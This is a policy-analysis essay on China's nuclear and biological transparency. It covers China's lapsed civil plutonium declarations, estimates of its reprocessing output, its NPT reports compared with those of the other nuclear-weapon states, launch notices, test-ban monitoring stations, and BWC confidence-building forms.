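Some of the uranium in a working reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Plutonium makes up only about 1% of the used fuel, which is so radioactive that it is hard to steal or misuse. To extract the plutonium, a reprocessing plant chops up the fuel and dissolves it in nitric acid at about 90°C. It then chemically separates the uranium and plutonium from the waste, purifies them and turns them into oxides, as Kobayashi (2026) explains in *Satellite Image Analysis*. Power companies can mix the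 separated plutonium with uranium to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel.

Separated plutonium can also be used in a bomb without enrichment. Kobayashi's *Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings* (2025) estimates that one warhead takes about 3.5 kg, so 100 kg would be enough for nearly 30. Governments treat even plutonium from ordinary power reactors as sensitive, although it is poorly suited to weapons. Only about half of it is the isotope that weapons designers want, and another isotope gives off heat that can damage the warhead.

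A country that separates more plutonium than its reactors can use has to store the surplus. Its neighbours can't tell from outside whether the material is meant for reactors or warheads, and this matters more to them as the stock grows. Publishing the size of the stock doesn't reveal the country's intentions, but it lets neighbours estimate the most plutonium from that stock that could go into weapons.

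### Nine governments and a form

In December 1992 the IAEA began a series of meetings for the countries with the most civil plutonium. They were worried about growing civil stocks and the material that dismantled warheads would release. The participants chose to agree on rules among themselves instead of having the IAEA mediate, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2010), an American research group.

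Nine states adopted the resulting guidelines at the end of 1997: Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The text is in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/549. The guidelines cover storage, guarding, accounting and exports as well as reporting.

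Each government is to publish yearly figures for its separated plutonium and an estimate of the plutonium still inside its used fuel. It should also explain its plans for the material from time to time. The form for separated plutonium has four lines: material in store at reprocessing plants, material in the course of manufacture, unused MOX fuel, and material held elsewhere. Governments round the figures to the nearest 100 kg and can enter amounts below 50 kg as "less than 50 kg". They also repeat the previous year's figures in brackets, so if a government misses a year, its next report can supply some of the missing figures.

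China promised less than most of the others. In its note of December 1997, it agreed to provide the statement on separated plutonium and the explanation of its plans, but not the estimate for used fuel. IPFM's *China declared no civilian plutonium in 2008 and 2009* (2011) noted that China, unlike the others, gave no figure for used fuel. This omission makes China's reports less informative, but they were complete by the standard it had accepted.

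China also said that it would count surplus military plutonium only after transferring it to peaceful use. Russia made the same reservation. The American figure, by contrast, includes 44.8 tonnes "held elsewhere", most of which is probably still weapon parts.

The nine governments described the guidelines as policies they had decided to adopt, and a government can change its policy. The guidelines set no date for the yearly statement, and the IAEA only circulates what it receives. Kobayashi writes that the guidelines "require" the nuclear-weapon states to report, which is too strong. However, China's last note, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), said that China was reporting "in accordance with China's commitment".

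A mistake by Russia shows how little these declarations are checked. IPFM (2015) suspected an error in Russia's figure for the end of 2014, then learned that Russia had meant to declare roughly 50 tonnes. Russia gave the figure as 52 tonnes in its next report. Outside researchers could spot the problem because Russia had published a figure every year and this one didn't fit.

### China's reports from 1998 to 2017

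The IAEA web page *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies*, which shares its title with the 1998 document, lists the notes each government has sent, and the table gives China's. The page does not show which years the 1999 note covered, but 1997 and 1998 are the only years missing from the rest of the series.

| Stock at the end of | Date of China's note | Months after the end of the year |
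|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13 February 1998 | 13 |
| Probably 1997 and 1998 | 13 December 1999 | 23 and 11 |
| 1999, 2000 and 2001 | 28 September 2001 and 3 September 2002 | 8 to 21 |
| 2002 | 26 June 2003 | 6 |
| 2003 | 23 March 2004 | 3 |
| 2004 | 8 March 2005 | 2 |
| 2005 | 11 April 2006 | 3 |
| 2006 | 26 March 2007 | 3 |
| 2007 | 3 March 2008 | 2 |
| 2008 and 2009 | 21 December 2010 | 24 and 12 |
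| 2010 | 27 June 2011 | 6 |
| 2011 | 5 September 2012 | 8 |
| 2012 | 6 September 2013 | 8 |
| 2013 | 24 July 2014 | 7 |
| 2014 | 6 July 2015 | 6 |
| 2015 | 28 August 2016 | 8 |
| 2016 | 18 September 2017 | 9 |
| 2017 to 2024 | None | |

China declared no separated civil plutonium for the end of 2008 or 2009. At the end of 2010 it had 13.8 kg, all in store at a reprocessing plant. The figure was the same three years later, according to IPFM's *China has not separated any plutonium in 2013* (2014). At the end of 2016 it was 40.9 kg.

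All these amounts are below 50 kg, so China could have reported each as "less than 50 kg", as Belgium still does for some of its holdings. Instead it gave figures to the nearest 100 grams. The figures were also unflattering, because they showed that China's only civil reprocessing plant had separated nothing for three years. That is some reason to believe them, though a government with a hidden stock would have reported low numbers too.

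The current gap in China's reporting is longer than the earlier one, which lasted from March 2008 to December 2010 and ended when China reported two years at once. In 2019 an observer could reasonably have expected China to catch up again. But four reports were missing by October 2021, according to IPFM's *2020 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to the IAEA* (2021), and eight by 2 March 2026, according to its *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). In July 2026 Kobayashi still described China's reporting as suspended.

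A report can exist without appearing on the IAEA's website. Britain sent its figures for 2023 in September 2024, but the agency didn't put them online until June 2025, according to IPFM's *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025). A similar delay might explain why one Chinese report was missing from the website for some months, but it can't explain why eight are missing.

### The other eight

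The next table compares the nine states. The stock figures come from IPFM's 2026 summary, and the report counts come from that summary and the IAEA's list.

| State | Separated civil plutonium in the country, end of 2024 | Reports for the eight years 2017 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 140.9 tonnes | 8 |
| France | 113.7 tonnes | 8 |
| Russia | 66.1 tonnes | 8 |
| United States | 49.4 tonnes | 6 |
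| Japan | 8.6 tonnes, with another 35.8 abroad | 8 |
| Belgium | Small amounts, reported as less than 50 kg | 8 |
| Switzerland | Less than 2 kg | 8 |
| Germany | None | 8 |
| China | Not reported | 0 |

Germany has had nothing to declare for five years but still fills in the form. Switzerland often sends its report within a few weeks of the new year. Japan has reported for every year since 1996 and has never taken more than 12 months to do so.

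The other countries often report late. Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery* mentioned occasional delays of up to a year, but some have been much longer. Belgium reported its 2005 stock in February 2008, almost 26 months after that year ended, and the United States took about 20 months to report its stock for 2017. The United States also sent no report for 2019 or 2023, though its 2024 report included some of the 2023 data.

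China's record up to 2017 was ordinary. It reported late about as often as Belgium or the United States, and from 2003 to 2008 it was among the quickest to report. After 2017, it was the only country in the group to miss two or more years in a row.

### Estimating the missing figures

IAEA inspectors can't supply the missing number, because China doesn't offer any reprocessing plants for inspection. Outsiders have to estimate it from what they know about the plants.

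Until recently the only plant that mattered was a pilot plant at Plant 404, an old military site in Gansu province. It can process 50 tonnes of used fuel a year. If the fuel is 0.9% plutonium, the plant can separate at most 50,000 kg × 0.009 = 450 kg of plutonium a year. IPFM uses 500 kg, which implies that the fuel is 1% plutonium.

A plant's capacity is a poor guide to its output. The pilot plant started up in about 2010, and by the end of 2016 China had declared 40.9 kg of plutonium. At full capacity the plant would have separated that much in one month. Kobayashi attributes the slow start to a series of technical defects. Reprocessing is difficult work with highly radioactive liquids, and a new plant may spend long periods shut down for repairs. An operator may also have little reason to hurry if no reactor needs the plutonium yet.

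Researchers disagree about when the plant began to work properly. IPFM relies on a conference report that the plant reached its normal rate in 2017. Kobayashi, citing earlier work by the same IPFM analyst, Hui Zhang, puts stable operation at around 2019. The choice of date changes the estimate by about a tonne, and the assumed operating rate can change it even more. The table shows estimates for the end of 2025 under four sets of assumptions, including the 40.9 kg that China declared in 2017.

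| Assumption about the pilot plant | Yearly output | Stock at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full capacity from the start of 2017, fuel 1% plutonium | 500 kg | 4.5 tonnes |
| Full capacity from the start of 2019, fuel 1% plutonium | 500 kg | 3.5 tonnes |
| Full capacity from the start of 2019, fuel 0.9% plutonium | 450 kg | 3.2 tonnes |
| Half capacity from the start of 2019, fuel 0.9% plutonium | 225 kg | 1.6 tonnes |

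IPFM's estimate of 4 to 5 tonnes is therefore close to the most the pilot plant could have produced. It assumes that the plant, after years of trouble, ran at full capacity for nine years without a serious stoppage. That is possible, but 2 to 4 tonnes seems a safer guess. Even 2 tonnes would be about 50 times the last figure China declared.

The estimates will soon become much less certain, because China is opening larger plants at Jinta, also in Gansu. The first can process 200 tonnes of fuel a year, enough to yield about 2 tonnes of plutonium. China has not announced that this plant is running, but reprocessing needs a lot of heat, and satellite pictures from November 2024 and January 2026 show plumes above the six chimneys of a gas-fired steam plant next door. IPFM concludes from this that the reprocessing plant started by mid-2025 and perhaps in late 2024.

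Steam suggests that a plant is working, but analysts can infer very little from it about how much fuel the plant has dissolved. Plumes are also easier to see in cold weather, so their absence from a summer picture doesn't show that the plant is idle. Experts disagree about the second plant at Jinta, which is the same size. IPFM thinks that it is complete and may already be running, whereas Kobayashi expects it to open by the early 2030s. A third is under construction.

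Any plutonium that China has made into fuel and put in a reactor would have to be subtracted from the total, though this is probably very little so far. China has built a MOX factory at Jinta, which IPFM had expected to supply the second of two fast reactors at Xiapu, in Fujian province. That reactor would need about a tonne of plutonium a year. But *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang, 2026) cites an industry source who says the reactor is using enriched uranium from Russia. If so, most of the plutonium from Gansu is still in storage.

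A single new report from China would settle much of this. It would give the stock for that year and, in brackets, the figure for the year before, which would show how fast the stock was growing.

### Why China stopped

According to Kobayashi, China has given no clear reason for stopping the reports, not even in its 2025 white paper. Every explanation is therefore an inference, based mostly on timing.

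China may have stopped reporting because it did not want to reveal how its plants were performing, but that is a poor explanation for why it hasn't started again. Comparing the figures up to 2016 with the pilot plant's capacity had already exposed the plant's failures, and if stable operation began only in 2019, the reports for 2017 and 2018 would have been embarrassing too. But China had published bad figures for years, apparently without minding, and by now the figures should look respectable.

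Administrative confusion could also have started the lapse. The guidelines set no deadline and the IAEA sends nobody to ask for a missing report, so a change of staff or duties could easily leave no office responsible for it. Something similar may explain the gap from 2008 to 2010. But no public evidence links the present gap to such a change, and confusion should not last nine years. Other governments have complained, including Japan at the NPT Review Conference, so Chinese diplomats know that the reports are missing. China also has the staff for this kind of work, since it files its much longer chemical declarations on time three times a year.

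Worsening relations with the United States fit the timing better, but Russia's behaviour is a strong reason to doubt this explanation. China's next report would have been due in 2018, when Washington began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and American officials have since accused Beijing of resisting talks on nuclear risks. Yet Russia has continued to report its civil plutonium every year, even though its relations with Washington became far worse than China's after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. China also kept up its chemical declarations, which American officials can read. Bad relations may have made China less willing to cooperate voluntarily, but they don't explain why it stopped this report in particular.

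The most serious suspicion is that China wants the plutonium for weapons, or wants the option of using it for them later. Kobayashi noticed that IPFM's estimate of China's military plutonium had stayed at 2.9 tonnes while the number of warheads grew from 350 in 2022 to 500 in 2024. He asked whether China had added civil plutonium to its military stock, though he also thought the figures might be out of date or within the 0.6-tonne margin of error.

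There may be no puzzle, because the estimate of 2.9 tonnes must include the plutonium already inside warheads, so building another warhead would not change the total. By Kobayashi's account, the estimate starts from 3.2 tonnes produced and subtracts only about 360 kg for nuclear tests and for making warheads, whereas 350 warheads with 3.5 kg each would contain more than 1.2 tonnes. Even the 600 warheads that China was thought to have in 2025 would need only 2.1 tonnes, so China has not needed civil plutonium for the build-up so far.

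China might need more plutonium for weapons in future. The Pentagon expects it to have more than a thousand warheads by 2030. A thousand would need about 3.5 tonnes, which is the top of the estimated range for China's military stock. The pilot plant's output would still be an awkward source, since it comes from ordinary power reactors. China's fast reactors could make much better weapons material, but Russia supplied them on terms that rule out military use. The Institute for Science and International Security also found signs that an old military reactor at Plant 821, in Sichuan, could run again, but called this conclusion highly uncertain.

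The timing does not prove a military purpose either. When the reports stopped, China had declared enough plutonium for about a dozen warheads, so it had hardly anything to divert. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst at a United Nations research institute, told The Japan Times (2023) that the fast-reactor programme could well be purely civilian, but that the end of the reports made him nervous. His assessment seems about right. A government with a purely civilian programme could easily reassure its neighbours by filling in a one-page form, and China has chosen for years not to do so.

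Perhaps the simplest explanation is that China was willing to publish its plutonium stock while the stock was tiny, and became less willing once it was about to grow. This would fit China's general view that each state should decide how open to be about nuclear matters. China need not have had a secret plan to build bombs. It may only have wanted to keep its options open and avoid being asked about them. The explanation is hard to test, but unlike the others it accounts for both the careful early figures and the long silence.

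China has often complained about Japan's plutonium stock, as New Paradigms Forum's *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile* notes. Japan has published its figures every year since 1994, according to JAIF, the country's nuclear industry association, so Chinese diplomats can cite the exact size of the stock. Japanese diplomats have to rely on estimates of China's stock, which range from under 2 tonnes to about 5.

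## Reports on nuclear forces to the NPT review conferences

China no longer publishes its civil plutonium stock, but it still reports on its nuclear forces to the other members of the NPT. Its latest report, from April 2026, describes when China would use nuclear weapons, who commands them and which missiles it has shown in public, but does not give the number of warheads. Omitting the number does not break any promise, because the five nuclear-weapon states never agreed to publish numbers.

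### What the five promised in 2010

NPT members review the treaty at a conference roughly every five years, after a series of preparatory meetings. The latest conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 (UK government, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*). Article VI obliges members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but no inspectorate judges whether the five nuclear-weapon states are doing so. Reports have become the main substitute (Hartwell 2026, *Reporting Practices in the NPT*).

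The demand for reports grew out of the members' decision in 1995 to make the treaty permanent, which meant that countries without nuclear weapons lost some of their leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states. In return they wanted more ways to hold the five to account, according to Hartwell and Spilman (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*. The 2000 conference encouraged "regular reports" but left their contents vague. In 2008 Japan proposed that the five report on warheads, delivery systems, dismantlement and fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb).

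The 2010 conference adopted a plan of 64 actions, three of which deal with reports. Action 5 called on the five nuclear-weapon states to report in 2014 on their progress towards disarmament. Action 20 asked all members to report regularly, and Action 21 encouraged the five to agree on a standard form.

The five nuclear-weapon states agreed on a common framework for their reports in 2013, with France leading the work. It consists of main headings for disarmament, non-proliferation, peaceful uses of nuclear energy and other measures, with subheadings under disarmament for doctrine, weapons and transparency. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of states, had drafted a form for reporting detailed data, but the five did not include such requirements in their framework.

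Hartwell thinks the framework has lasted because it lets states choose what to report under each heading. This freedom also makes completeness almost meaningless as a test, since a report with something under every heading is complete even if it leaves out the warheads.

### What China reports

China has used the common framework at least three times: in 2014, for the August 2022 conference, and in April 2026. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China submitted the latest report on 17 April, ten days before the conference opened. Britain had published the final version of its report, the *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026), on 26 February, and France (2025) had reported the year before. Ten days gave other governments little time to study China's report and prepare questions, but there was no fixed deadline and the American report also came late.

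China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the government submitted the report "as required by" the 2010 action plan, but Guo called it a voluntary measure, according to China Daily. Either description is defensible for a political commitment, though a government that considers a report voluntary will probably put less in it.

The report is fairly informative about doctrine. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and never to use or threaten to use them against countries that have none. Its forces stay at a "moderate" level of alert in normal times, and only the Central Military Commission can order a higher one. China is also improving its early warning and response speed. With good early warning, it could fire back before an attacker's missiles landed and could still describe this as second use.

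The report also names five missiles that China displayed at a parade on 3 September 2025. One is launched from aircraft, one from submarines and three from land. The report therefore shows that China has all three kinds of force, but does not give the number of missiles in any of them.

In the report, China mentions closed weapons facilities in Chongqing, Qinghai and elsewhere, and supports a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons, but does not declare that it has stopped producing such material. The other four nuclear-weapon states under the NPT all say that they have stopped. In March 2026 China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to see the 816 plant in Chongqing, which was abandoned when 85% built. The visit was evidence that China once gave up a nuclear project, but the diplomats could not learn from it what China's working plants are making.

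### The five compared

Hartwell compared the disarmament sections of the five reports from 2022 item by item. He works for BASIC, a British think tank, and the British government funded the project, so his praise for British reporting deserves a little caution. His entries for China, however, match what China wrote in 2026. The first four rows below follow his comparison, and the last two update it.

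| Item | China | United States | United Kingdom | France | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads, 2022 | No figure | Total stockpile | Upper limit | Upper limit | No total; refers to treaty limits |
| Fissile material, 2022 | Past cutbacks, no quantities | Quantities | Production halt, no quantities | Production halt and dismantled plants | Production halt and past disposal of weapons uranium |
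| Dismantlement, 2022 | Not addressed | Cumulative totals | Past cuts, no specific figures | Past cuts, few figures | Indirectly, through past treaties |
| Doctrine, 2022 | No first use | Deterrence, with detail on forces and alert | Minimum deterrence, with emphasis on NATO | Deterrence, with the option of one nuclear warning | Detailed conditions for use |
| Warhead figures by 2026 | Still none | No new figure since 2024 | Ceiling of 260 | No more figures after March 2026 | Figures that date from 2022 |
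| Discussing the report | No session offered in its transparency section | Side event in 2026 | Presented in 2026 | Side event in 2025 | Reluctant to make it part of the conference |

China gives the least data of the five nuclear-weapon states, but some of the gaps are less telling than others. It never built an arsenal on the American or Soviet scale, so it has fewer retired warheads to report as dismantled. Its promise of no first use is also simpler to state than the conditions the others attach to their weapons. The missing warhead figure is harder to excuse, because even Russia, which gave no national total in 2022, could cite treaty limits.

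Hartwell does not compare delivery systems separately. Outsiders can count many of them from satellite pictures, which show silos and submarines. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* puts China's strategic launchers at about 550, including silos that do not yet hold a missile, compared with fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States and about 96 for Britain and France together.

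Discussing a report in person can bring out what the written text omits. The United States (2026) told the conference on 1 May that it had held a voluntary event the day before to discuss its report. British Pugwash (2026), a disarmament group, says Britain presented its report too. At a preparatory meeting in 2025, France handed out a document that matched its report to the actions agreed in 2010.

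China prefers to discuss nuclear matters with other governments in private. From August 2024 to August 2025, it coordinated the meetings of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states and brought their experts together in Dubai. China says the talks covered nuclear policy and strategic risks. Other NPT members can't tell whether anyone asked China about its warheads or how it answered.

### The 2026 conference

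Better reporting looked like one of the few subjects members might agree on. Many states supported a new template from the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, which set out different expectations for countries with and without nuclear weapons. Many also wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to report twice in each review cycle and then discuss their reports.

Neither China nor Russia was enthusiastic. China's Foreign Ministry repeated that transparency should be voluntary, and added that countries involved in nuclear sharing, such as those hosting American bombs, should also be open about it. Russia warned in its report that an "ill-considered policy" on transparency could increase strategic risks (*Messages from Moscow*, Strategic Simplicity newsletter, 2026).

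The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, put forward four versions of a final document, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), but none won consensus. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that this was the third failure in a row and that Viet called it "disastrous for this regime".

The immediate cause of the document's failure was apparently an American demand for references to Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), which also accused all five nuclear-armed states of intransigence. China's secrecy was not the cause. In its closing statement, France still saw progress on transparency and said the five had committed to a dialogue on reducing risks. But the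 members adopted no new rules, so the 2010 plan remains the main basis for reporting, and China can send an equally bare report to the next conference without breaking its promise.

### Why China withholds its numbers

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claims to practise "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security". It argues that the five nuclear-weapon states have forces of different sizes and face different threats, so they cannot all be open about the same things. It also says that too much openness of the wrong kind could upset the strategic balance.

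A country with a small nuclear force can make an attack on it look much more dangerous by keeping the number of its missiles secret, without building any more. Suppose an attacker could destroy nine-tenths of the country's missiles before they left the ground. If the country has announced that it has 50, the attacker expects five to survive and may hope to stop them with missile defences. If the attacker knows only that the number is between 50 and 200, as many as 20 might survive.

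China's worry about missile defence is genuine. In January 2025 the United States launched "Golden Dome", a programme for a global missile defence system with interceptors in space, which China criticises at length in its report. Even an imperfect defence would be a serious problem for a country that expected only a few of its missiles to survive a first strike.

China also argues, as in its 2025 white paper, that its intentions matter more than the size of its arsenal. The report calls China's promise of no first use, together with its defensive strategy, the "most practical measure of transparency". None of the other four nuclear-weapon states under the NPT has made this promise. If everyone believed it, China's neighbours would have much less reason to care whether it had 300 warheads or 600, because China would use them only if it were attacked with nuclear weapons first.

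But satellite images can't show whether a government intends to keep a promise, and it can abandon one in a crisis much faster than it can build 300 warheads. China has repeated this promise for decades, which makes it more credible than a new one would be. Still, a cautious neighbour has to plan for China's capabilities as well as its stated intentions.

The report also warns that disclosing sensitive information could harm non-proliferation and nuclear security. That risk justifies keeping warhead designs and storage sites secret, but it is a poor reason to withhold a total, which would not help anyone build or find a bomb.

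### The growth of the arsenal

By outside estimates, China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or roughly 83 a year. China would reach the Pentagon's forecast of 1,000 warheads in 2030 without speeding up, by adding 80 a year.

These estimates weaken the argument that China's force is too small for China to be open about it. If the force in the earlier example had 550 missiles, 55 would survive the same attack. An adversary would have to worry about retaliation even if it knew the exact total. China still benefits from uncertainty about its force, especially if American defences improve, but less than when the force was smaller.

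China is also thought to have more warheads than Britain and France combined, two countries that used to publish more about their forces. Britain's ceiling of 260 warheads and France's arsenal of about 290 add up to about 550. Britain publishes its ceiling without revealing the exact total or where its submarines are, and China could do the same. A ceiling of 800 warheads, for example, would leave an attacker unsure of the real number while giving neighbours some idea of where the build-up might end.

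The estimates are a less decisive test of China's claim that it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. China sets that minimum based on its own view of the threats it faces, so it could describe almost any arsenal this way. Golden Dome can't explain the whole increase, because China was thought to have about 500 warheads by 2024, before the programme began. Earlier American defences might explain more of it. Unless China gives a figure or explains how it works out what it needs, outsiders can't tell when its forces exceed the minimum.

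China says in its report that its force is "nowhere near" that of the United States or Russia. This is true of warheads, since the United States had 3,750 in September 2020, about six times the estimate for China in 2025. It is much less clear for launchers, because China has 550, more than two-thirds of the number that either of the other two is allowed. Some of China's silos are empty, so a full count of its warheads and loaded missiles would support its claim better.

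China's secrecy about its warheads probably hides less from the United States than from other countries, because American intelligence has satellites and other sources that most NPT members lack. A government in South-East Asia has to choose between a Pentagon estimate, an independent one and China's assurance that there is no arms race. China may prefer this to publishing a number that would attract criticism every time it rose, but it means that public estimates of China's warheads come largely from foreigners.

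### Openness elsewhere is shrinking too

The United States has been the most open of the five nuclear-weapon states about its warheads. In 2010 the Obama administration declassified the size of the stockpile back to 1962, including the September 2009 figure of 5,113 warheads. The Biden administration published newer figures in 2021 and 2024, but the United States has released none since. In May 2026 it was still citing stockpile information from September 2023 as evidence of its transparency.

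Britain has become more secretive in stages. In 2010 it announced that it had fewer than 160 operationally available warheads and no more than 225 in total. It had planned to cut the total to 180 by the mid-2020s, but in its 2021 defense review it raised the ceiling to 260, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021). In the same review, Britain said it would stop publishing figures for operational warheads, deployed warheads and deployed missiles.

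France went further on 2 March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in warheads and said that France would no longer give figures for its arsenal (Flatoff 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*). According to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, the secrecy was meant to make adversaries less certain of what they faced, and better missile defences were one reason for the build-up. This reasoning is very close to China's, and if France asked China for a warhead total, it would be asking for a figure that it now withholds about its own arsenal.

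Governments seem more willing to publish figures on their nuclear stockpiles when the stockpiles are shrinking. Published figures show that the American stockpile shrank by more than a quarter between 2009 and 2020. Britain and France each announced an increase in their arsenal and a cut in disclosure at the same time. China stopped reporting its civil plutonium shortly before the stock was likely to grow. These are only a few cases, and the American pause in disclosure since 2024 may have another cause. But the pattern suggests that a voluntary promise to report is least reliable when other countries most want the information.

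Hartwell and Spilman note that such disclosures are reversible and that outsiders often can't verify them. Even so, a published number stays useful after the government stops updating it. Analysts can start from France's old figure and adjust it as they see new submarines or missiles. China has never given such a figure in its reports under the common framework, so an error in one year's estimate can carry over into the next.

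### Notice of missile launches

Besides disclosing numbers, a nuclear power can notify other governments before it tests a long-range missile, so that their radar operators do not mistake the test for an attack. China has had a formal agreement with Russia on such notices since 2009, and in December 2020 the two countries extended it by ten years. Chinese and American officials have discussed regular notices but have not put a similar arrangement in place.

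In September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. China says it notified Russia, the United States and other countries beforehand. On 6 July 2026 it tested another long-range missile, this time from a submarine and with a dummy warhead. The United States complained that it had received only a few hours' warning, less than other established nuclear powers give (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026). Australia, New Zealand and Japan also had little notice (MarineLink, *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With Missile Test*, 2026).

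*China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports a Chinese defence spokesman's statement that the notice demonstrated the armed forces' openness. The two governments did not really dispute the facts. A few hours' notice is enough to tell a radar crew that a launch is a test, but it gives a distant government very little time to warn ships and aircraft or to ask what is going on. China's notice therefore served the most important purpose of such notices and did little for the others. It broke no deadline, because China had no launch agreement with Washington.

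The United States has proposed that all five nuclear-weapon states notify one another of launches, but it said in May 2026 that they had not agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The proposal may get another chance in the dialogue on reducing nuclear risks that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders announced in Shenzhen on 19 November. An agreement with a fixed notice period would make China's conduct much easier to judge than it was in July.

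### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but still has not entered into force. Its preparatory organisation is nevertheless building a worldwide network to detect explosions. Seismic stations record tremors, infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive traces from the air.

China has undertaken to build 11 stations and a laboratory. By April 2026 it had finished all of them except an infrasound station in Beijing, and it was still looking for a site for that one. The organisation had certified six of the 11 stations, most recently the one at Kunming in August 2025, and work on certifying two more had begun. This is slow for a 30-year-old treaty. China's report lists each station's status but not the share of time for which each one sends data, which would be a better measure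 of cooperation.

The network became more important in February 2026, when the United States gave details of its allegation that China had conducted a nuclear test. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists the responses. The head of the test-ban organisation issued statements on 6 February, the day the United States gave the details, and on 17 February. China responded to the allegation on 11 February. On 19 February, the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR published a preliminary assessment of the event, which took place near Lop Nor, in western China, on 22 June 2020.

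China says it has kept to its moratorium on nuclear tests. Outsiders can check this claim against seismic data, because seismic waves cross borders and NORSAR did not need China's permission to study them. The data may not show whether the event was a nuclear test if it was very small. Radioactive traces could be stronger evidence, since a chemical explosion does not produce them, but an underground test may leak too little for any station to detect.

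## Biological reports that nobody verifies

A nuclear test shakes the ground, but a military laboratory can grow anthrax without producing any signal that a foreign station could detect. The Biological Weapons Convention gives inspectors no right to enter such a laboratory. Instead, its members send one another a set of forms each year. China has sent them every year since 1989, which few other members have done, but the United States says China's forms leave out military laboratories and an entire past weapons programme.

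### Why there is no inspectorate

Diplomats negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors. Western governments settled for a treaty without inspections, partly because many military officers thought germs made poor weapons. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where China can veto an investigation.

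Biological weapons are also hard to inspect for. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a facility's records, but bacteria multiply. A strain that doubles every 30 minutes would grow about a million-fold in ten hours, so with enough nutrients one milligram could become a kilogram. A government could destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a single vial afterwards.

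The ban also depends on purpose. Under a rule known as the general purpose criterion, members may keep any germ or toxin for peaceful or protective work, in types and quantities that suit the work. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of a series of meeting reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, notes that this keeps the ban relevant to germs nobody has discovered yet. It also means that a scientist who exposes mice to airborne plague may be testing a permitted vaccine or a banned weapon with the same equipment.

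Inspectors can still learn a lot. In 1995 UN inspectors exposed Iraq's biological programme partly by asking why the country had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. But Iraq had to accept the inspectors because it had just lost a war, and they needed years of access.

### The forms

Members agreed on the yearly reports in 1986, exchanged the first ones in 1987 and expanded them in 1991, according to *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the Convention's small secretariat. The reports were meant to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about biological work.

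| Form | What a state reports | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest safety levels: name, place and type of work | Most laboratories at lower safety levels |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence research programmes | Possibly civilian programmes, since the wording is unclear |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | Outbreaks that the state considers normal |
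| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | The content of unpublished research |
| E | Laws and regulations | How well officials enforce them |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | Anything earlier |
| G | Plants that make vaccines for people | Plants that make only animal vaccines |

Members dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011.

The two parts of Form A matter most for current activity. A laboratory that handles Ebola needs the highest level of containment, so a state lists it in part 1 regardless of who runs it. Much work with toxins needs less containment, because toxins can't spread from person to person. A military toxin laboratory may therefore appear in a report only if the government regards its work as biodefence and lists it in part 2.

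Form G covers vaccine plants because they have large fermenters and staff who know how to grow germs safely in bulk. Animal vaccine plants have much the same equipment, and Russia has proposed adding them to the form.

Form F differs from the other forms because it covers the past and a truthful answer may be embarrassing. The Soviet Union submitted a report every year from 1987 to 1991 while it ran the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

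States can also tick a box on the cover sheet for "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". The support unit found that governments understand these boxes differently, which makes even simple statistics unreliable.

Nobody is responsible for checking what states write, and the unit has no mandate to analyse it. The unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, told members in August 2025 that the reports "are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". He was warning them not to use the reports to judge compliance, though the reports are declarations in the broad sense. His remarks are in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

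Other governments could check the reports themselves, but few seem to try. At a workshop in 2024, Feakes's unit asked the officials who prepare the reports how often they read other countries' reports. Of the roughly 60 who replied, 29% said they never did, 30% hardly ever and 7% regularly. The sample was small and self-selected, and intelligence agencies may well read the reports more carefully. Still, a government that left out a laboratory would have little reason to fear questions from most other members.

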